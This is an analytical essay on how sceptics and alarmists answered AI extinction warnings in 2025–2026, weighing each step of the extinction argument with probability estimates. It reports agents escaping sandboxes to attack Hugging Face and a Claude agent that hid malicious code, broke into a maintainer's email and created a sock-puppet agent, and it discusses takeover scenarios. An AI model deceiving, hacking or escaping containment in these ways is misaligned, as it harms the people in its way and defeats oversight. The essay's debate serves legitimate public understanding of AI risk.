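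Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed people, how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everybody would remain difficult, and how well society will respond. The first concerns step 2 of the extinction argument and the next two concern steps 3 to 5, so the sceptics' low estimate came as much from small doubts at several points as from a large doubt at one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the sceptics' dates for superintelligence as a question for further research.

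Field's data link the same people's beliefs about how far away AGI is and whether it can be controlled, but they record degrees of agreement, not probabilities. They cannot show whether someone who thinks AGI is far away would also expect it to be safe.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey could provide part of the answer without new interviews. It asked 1,714 people when they expected HLMI to arrive, and nearly all respondents also estimated how bad its effects might be. Grace and colleagues report the two sets of answers separately in their main results, but they have published the anonymous data. Other researchers could use it to check whether people who expect HLMI late think extremely bad outcomes are more or less likely, once it arrives, than people who expect it soon. If they think such outcomes are more likely, many of the calmer researchers would have reason for alarm as their expected dates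 moved closer, whereas faster progress alone would worry them much less if they think the outcomes are less likely.

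## 2025 and 2026: how doubters and optimists answered warnings of extinction

Surveys seldom show why a researcher is calm about AI, but people who answer a warning in public usually give their reasons. Those who answered the warnings of 2025 and 2026 rejected different steps of the extinction argument, and people who rejected the same step sometimes wanted opposite policies.

### A book and a call for prohibition

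Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. Earlier that year, MIRI had said it expected extinction if researchers built superintelligence with anything like their present understanding and methods, a condition the book's title leaves out. MIRI also thinks governments can still prevent the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty barring anyone from running more than a handful of advanced AI chips without international monitoring, and they want governments to uphold it by force if necessary.

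The reviews were mixed. The *New York Times* reviewer likened the book to Scientology, as Gary Marcus recalls in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He thought it worked as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how humanity would die unconvincing. That account is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer and eventually releases an engineered virus. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration, so a reader who finds it far-fetched has a reason to doubt that route to extinction, but not every other route.

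In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still object to the ban, because it would stop useful work to prevent something they believe will never happen. Nobody knows exactly which system would cross the line into superintelligence, so an effective ban would have to stop research well before that point. The limit on chips in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty shows how much research that could cover.

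### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

The warning reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

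Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's announcement drew over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing.

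Hubinger's figure is an overall probability, so like any other p(doom), it doesn't separate the two factors. If he thought that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, and gave it a 70% chance of arriving within the decade, his risk of extinction given its arrival would be above 14%. If he gave it a 20% chance, that risk would be above 50%. His post doesn't give his probability that superintelligence will arrive by then. Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone is weaker still, because it fits almost any probability above zero.

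It is also unclear how far their jobs qualify them to judge. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a 2026 essay in *Prospect*, Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Marcus trusts their accounts of what their colleagues believe, but sees less reason to think they understand how the wider world works. Their expertise is most relevant to steps 2 and 3 of the extinction argument, since they see how fast models improve and how reliably training shapes them. It helps much less with step 5, which depends on biology, war and how societies respond to disasters.

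### Newport wants to stop companies from chasing what they can't build

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, answered within two days. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he denies step 2. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence because nobody knows how to and larger language models won't be nearly enough. He is also unsure of step 1, since nobody knows whether such machines are possible. He dismisses the reply that AI will work out the missing ideas for itself as a trope that futurists have repeated since Good's paper in the 1960s.

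In 2024, some people who thought the danger was speculative opposed California's SB 1047. Newport shares their doubt but wants somebody to intervene against the companies that build very large language models. He thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. He compares the test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest before it crashes. He would let other AI research go on, and points out that AI systems that predict protein structures and drive cars have little to do with language models.

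Newport's policy doesn't depend on his being right about superintelligence, because a reckless experiment is reckless whatever the people running it hope to achieve. His forecast is less secure, because an idea's age is no argument against it, and he wrote two months before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That finding doesn't show that the loop of AI speeding up AI research will lead to superintelligence, but Newport can no longer treat the loop as just a rhetorical device. Narayanan also doubts an intelligence explosion, but he takes the possibility of a closed loop seriously enough to want governments to regulate it.

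### Marcus doubts that everybody would die

Marcus replied on the same day as Newport but accepts much more of the argument. He says machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually, and he doesn't believe they are trying to take over the world now or will be soon. His main objection is to step 5. He says that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the annihilation of the species. He has never seen anyone do this well, and he thinks the people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

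This was already the least supported of the five steps, and complete annihilation is a demanding standard. Humans live on every continent, some of them in remote places, so some could survive a pandemic or a war that killed nearly everyone else. But if 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people survived, or 82 million, over 8 billion would still have died. Marcus's argument may rule out the literal claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title without making the future safe, and a government choosing a policy would hardly care whether a catastrophe killed everyone or nearly everyone.

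He thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is dangerous in itself. He would rather people dealt with the harms AI already does. He also finds it terrifying that the companies sincerely believe what they are building is dangerous and have found ways to justify building it.

### Pinker and Alexander on what "more intelligent" means

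The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the concept of superintelligence. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him as arguing that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only through observation and experiment. On this view, it makes little sense to extrapolate from animals to people to a machine that knows everything, so the argument fails at step 1.

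Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, answered that his argument doesn't depend on anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecasts, often without special training in either, so abilities in AI seem to rise together, as they do in humans and other animals. Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, but GPT-4 overcame that problem.

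Alexander is right that one can rank models by intelligence without believing that intelligence is a mysterious fluid, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just below the human level. His reply is weaker on Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that outscores people on every written test might still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, so the ranking doesn't show how much power the most intelligent machine would have.

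Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting the ending of AI 2027 in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He reports that Alexander puts the risk of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and one can support the first while doubting the second.

### LeCun blames the test environment

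LeCun still expects superhuman machines, and he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls the recent incidents with agents, including the one in July, totally preventable. He says the agents were doing what people had asked and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments that should have held them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. This view implies that the companies should improve their engineering and that their chief executives should do less to frighten people.

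LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped this attack. But with this explanation he denies only step 4. If the agents attacked another company because doing so helped them with their task, they would have done harm whenever they could, and the sandbox was the only protection. He and Russell argued in 2019 about the same kind of machine, one that does harm while fetching coffee.

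LeCun's formula for errors in language models also shows why containment alone is hard to rely on. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts to escape and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that all fail is only about 37%. The formula needn't hold, because engineers can fix the flaws they find, just as language models learned to correct their mistakes. But a more capable agent will also find flaws its designers missed.

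Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training language models on human ratings, gave an example in Toronto in November 2026. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he described a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete a challenge, the agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. A sandbox without internet access would have prevented this too, but it is still evidence about step 3, because the agent treated a person as an obstacle and tried to deceive them.

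### Altman and Brockman propose limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* in the company's name. They expect superintelligence and call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But they also want to limit how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

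Under the proposal, the leading companies would agree on a limit and have to show that their safeguards work before crossing it. They could raise the limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman's reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore think that solving step 3 would not by itself settle step 4, which is a large concession for optimists to make.

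*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) covers the proposed limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining them by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A limit on text prediction alone could miss dangers, because a model might stay within it while becoming much better at hacking.

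The proposal differs from the October 2025 call for a prohibition mainly in who has to be convinced. The signatories wanted scientific consensus and public support before anyone went ahead, while Altman and Brockman want the companies, which all have money at stake, to agree on standards. A limit of this kind would also fail if one serious competitor refused it.

### Christiano's rejoinder

Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, and said in November that he was speaking as a private citizen. In the first of three lectures, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a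 coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Christiano answers Marcus by leaving extinction out of his definition. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable. But he would count a takeover as the end of human self-government even if everyone lived. Someone who denies only step 5 therefore does not dispute his main warning.

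A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave two numbers that surveys rarely collect from the same person. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the industry doesn't slow down. Dividing the first by the second suggests a takeover risk of about 30% if superintelligence arrives. That figure is probably too low for a world where the industry doesn't slow down, because he said the risk of a takeover in the next year would then be significantly more than 10%.

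Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. A company that reached superintelligence might not dare to pause for safety if an adversary who had stolen its models or methods could overtake it. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fixing this might take six to 12 months. Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

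Christiano and LeCun agree that the companies' security is bad. LeCun concludes that competent engineers would prevent such incidents, so nobody needs to fear extinction. Christiano argues that companies which can't keep amateurs out are in no position to control a superintelligence next year, and he asks that they be required to fix their security before they make their models more capable. That requirement would make LeCun's conclusion safer.

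His urgency comes largely from the short timeline, which a doubter like Newport can dispute. If superintelligence is decades away, a year's pause now gains little. But better security would still be worthwhile, because stolen models can do harm long before they are superintelligent.

### Where the replies part

| Position | Step denied | Typical reply to a warning | Policy | Evidence that should change its holder's mind |
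|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies can't build superintelligence | 2, perhaps 1 | Nobody knows how, and bigger language models won't be enough | Restrain the companies that chase it and let other AI research continue | AI that keeps improving AI with little human help, and gets better at work that is hard to check |
| "Superintelligence" is a confused idea | 1 | Every mind is good at some problems and bad at others | Make real systems safe and ignore stories of doom | One system that beats the best experts in many unrelated fields, including practical ones |
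| Superintelligence will come but won't wipe us out | 5 | Nobody has explained how it would kill everyone | Deal with present harms and the companies' power | A route to extinction that specialists in biology and war don't know how to block |
| Good engineering will keep it under control | 3 and 4 | The incidents are preventable | Build better systems and stop frightening the public | Well-designed safeguards that fail more often as models improve |
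| It will be good if developers limit it | 3 and 4, under limits | We must keep building, but people must stay in charge | Shared limits that rise as safety improves | Models that pass the safety tests and then misbehave, or rivals that refuse any limit |
| It will probably take over if built soon | None, though some doubt 5 | It could happen within a few years | A ban, or a pause until security and alignment improve | Alignment methods that keep working on systems more capable than the people who test them |

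The same event can belong in several rows. The attack in July is evidence against the view that agents would stay where people put them, but it is little evidence against the claim that superintelligence is a confused idea. Anyone who says that no evidence could change their mind is no longer making a forecast.

### Does a catastrophe need an intelligence explosion?

Many people hear that superintelligence isn't coming and conclude that AI can't cause a catastrophe. The conclusion needs another premise. If s is the probability of superintelligence, c the risk if it arrives and w the risk of a comparable catastrophe if it doesn't, then

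p(catastrophe) = s × c + (1 − s) × w.

A doubter might put s at 2% and c at 50%, which contributes 1% to the total. If they also give weaker AI a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon, the other term is 98% × 3%, or about 2.9%. The total is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of it comes from weaker AI.

A doubter can argue that w is close to zero. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from today's companies, and the record so far supports him. But his forecast is about what weaker systems can do, and an argument that language models will never become superintelligent is not evidence for it.

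The economics writer Noah Smith increasingly doubts that discussions of AI safety focus on the right questions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he observes that almost every such conversation he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down before it starts. He summarises the evidence on both sides, including a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which ideas for AI research are probably getting harder to find.

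There are good reasons to share his doubt. None of the steps from 3 to 5 mentions speed. A machine with bad goals that could overcome human resistance would be just as dangerous if it took fifteen years to build as if it took one. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but it also means living for longer with systems that are dangerous without being superintelligent. If such systems carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be

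1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Speed still matters for some policies. Christiano's fear that a thief could overtake a company during a pause is much better founded if a few months' lead is decisive. An explosion could also happen inside one company before outsiders noticed. If AI progressed more slowly, governments could see each new danger and respond to it, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Showing that there will be no explosion would therefore weaken the case for an immediate pause more than the case for safety research.

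Williams thinks that collective decisions should allow for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong. Somebody who is 90% sure that superintelligence isn't coming, but who puts the risk of extinction at 30% if it does come, should still put the overall risk at 3%.

### Is "probably good" good enough?

Optimists sometimes pass from the claim that superintelligence will probably be good to the conclusion that people should build it. Suppose that success would be better than the present by an amount G, that failure would be worse by L, and that failure has a probability x. If the only alternative is to carry on as now, building it is worthwhile on average when

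(1 − x) × G > x × L, which means x < G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equally large, any risk below 50% is acceptable, so "probably good" is enough. If the loss is 20 times as large as the gain, the highest acceptable risk is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Building the machine would then be a mistake at Hubinger's 10%, even though a good outcome would be nine times as likely as a bad one. Bostrom reached a much higher limit in his timing model because he counted only people now alive and assumed that success would give them very long lives.

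Developers could also delay superintelligence instead of never building it. If waiting two years cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the outcome would be "probably good" in both cases, so the phrase wouldn't help anyone choose between building now and waiting. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they expect great benefits and still propose to hold back until safeguards are ready.

Axios compares Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. The comparison is partly unfair, because grounding an aircraft does little harm, whereas delaying a cure lets people die. But it also understates the problem, because passengers choose to fly, and nobody has asked most people whether they want superintelligence.

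People who work at these companies while fearing extinction usually justify it by arguing that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better for careful people to get there first. If the risk is 20% when a reckless company leads and 15% when a careful one does, the careful company does some good by competing. But if its competition makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 22%, the world would have been safer without it. People at every company can also believe that theirs is the careful one. So Anthropic could be trying its best, as Hubinger says, and still be gambling with people's lives, as Coxon complains.

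### Marketing and distraction

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Hubinger posted his estimate. Some people thought the post was a blunder. Others, Axios reports, thought it was calculated "fear marketing", reasoning that investors would assume a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

Marcus thinks that doom talk attracts investment, whatever its purpose. Each time people scream that AI will kill us all, he says, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". LeCun calls the chief executives' warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable, because they terrify the public. Both could be right, since investors and voters may react differently. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised a record sum of over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. So the warnings didn't frighten investors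 away, but they may not have attracted any either, because the company's very fast growth could also explain the demand.

Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives tone it down in the press to sound sensible. His resignation makes him more credible than a spokesman, and Marcus, who thinks the fear misplaced, accepts that at least some of the people who express it are sincere. Ball goes further than calling the fear marketing and describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. But he also notes that Bostrom and Hawking gave the same warning more than a decade ago. Good and Vinge gave versions of it before any of today's leading AI companies existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

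Even a self-interested warning can be true. If company leaders would predict extinction whether or not they had good reason to, their predictions aren't evidence either way, and readers have to judge the argument itself. The same applies to people who reassure the public. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the language models he criticises, but that doesn't make his criticism wrong.

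In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), a lecturer in digital humanities argues that debates about hypothetical machines distract from real suffering. His examples are warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm and people whose neighbourhoods are targeted by automated weapons. He also argues that these debates benefit the people who build AI by presenting them as the only ones who can protect humanity from it. As evidence, he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentions labour and civil rights but puts its strictest duties on developers of very large models.

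Lawmakers' time is limited, so the two concerns do compete for it to some extent. But President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so the parts about labour and discrimination were lost along with those about existential risk rather than crowded out by them. The two concerns can also support each other. Newport used the panic over extinction to call for action against careless experiments that had already done harm, and rules on security testing or outside inspection would help against both kinds of danger. The concerns conflict more over research money and over rules that apply only above some threshold of computing power, since these would do little for a warehouse worker.

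O'Sullivan's point that the companies cast themselves as guardians is better supported, because their leaders warn of the danger and ask to help manage it. That counts against letting them write the rules. MIRI also believes the warning, but it wants to stop these companies from building superintelligence at all.

### Opponents who signed the same statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition. By 24 November, more than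 a thousand people had signed.

They disagree deeply about AI. Soares believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Tegmark argued in the Munk Debate that AI is an existential threat. Pinker and Marcus reject the predictions of extinction. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, also signed.

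The wording makes this possible because the signatories report Anthropic's warning about loss of control without saying whether they believe it. Those who believe it can object that the company is racing towards the danger, and those who don't can object that it exploits a false fear to gain power. Both can dislike the concentration of power, and the statement doesn't commit them to a ban, a pause or any particular law. Soares would want governments to stop Anthropic's rivals too, while Verdon would want those rivals to go faster.
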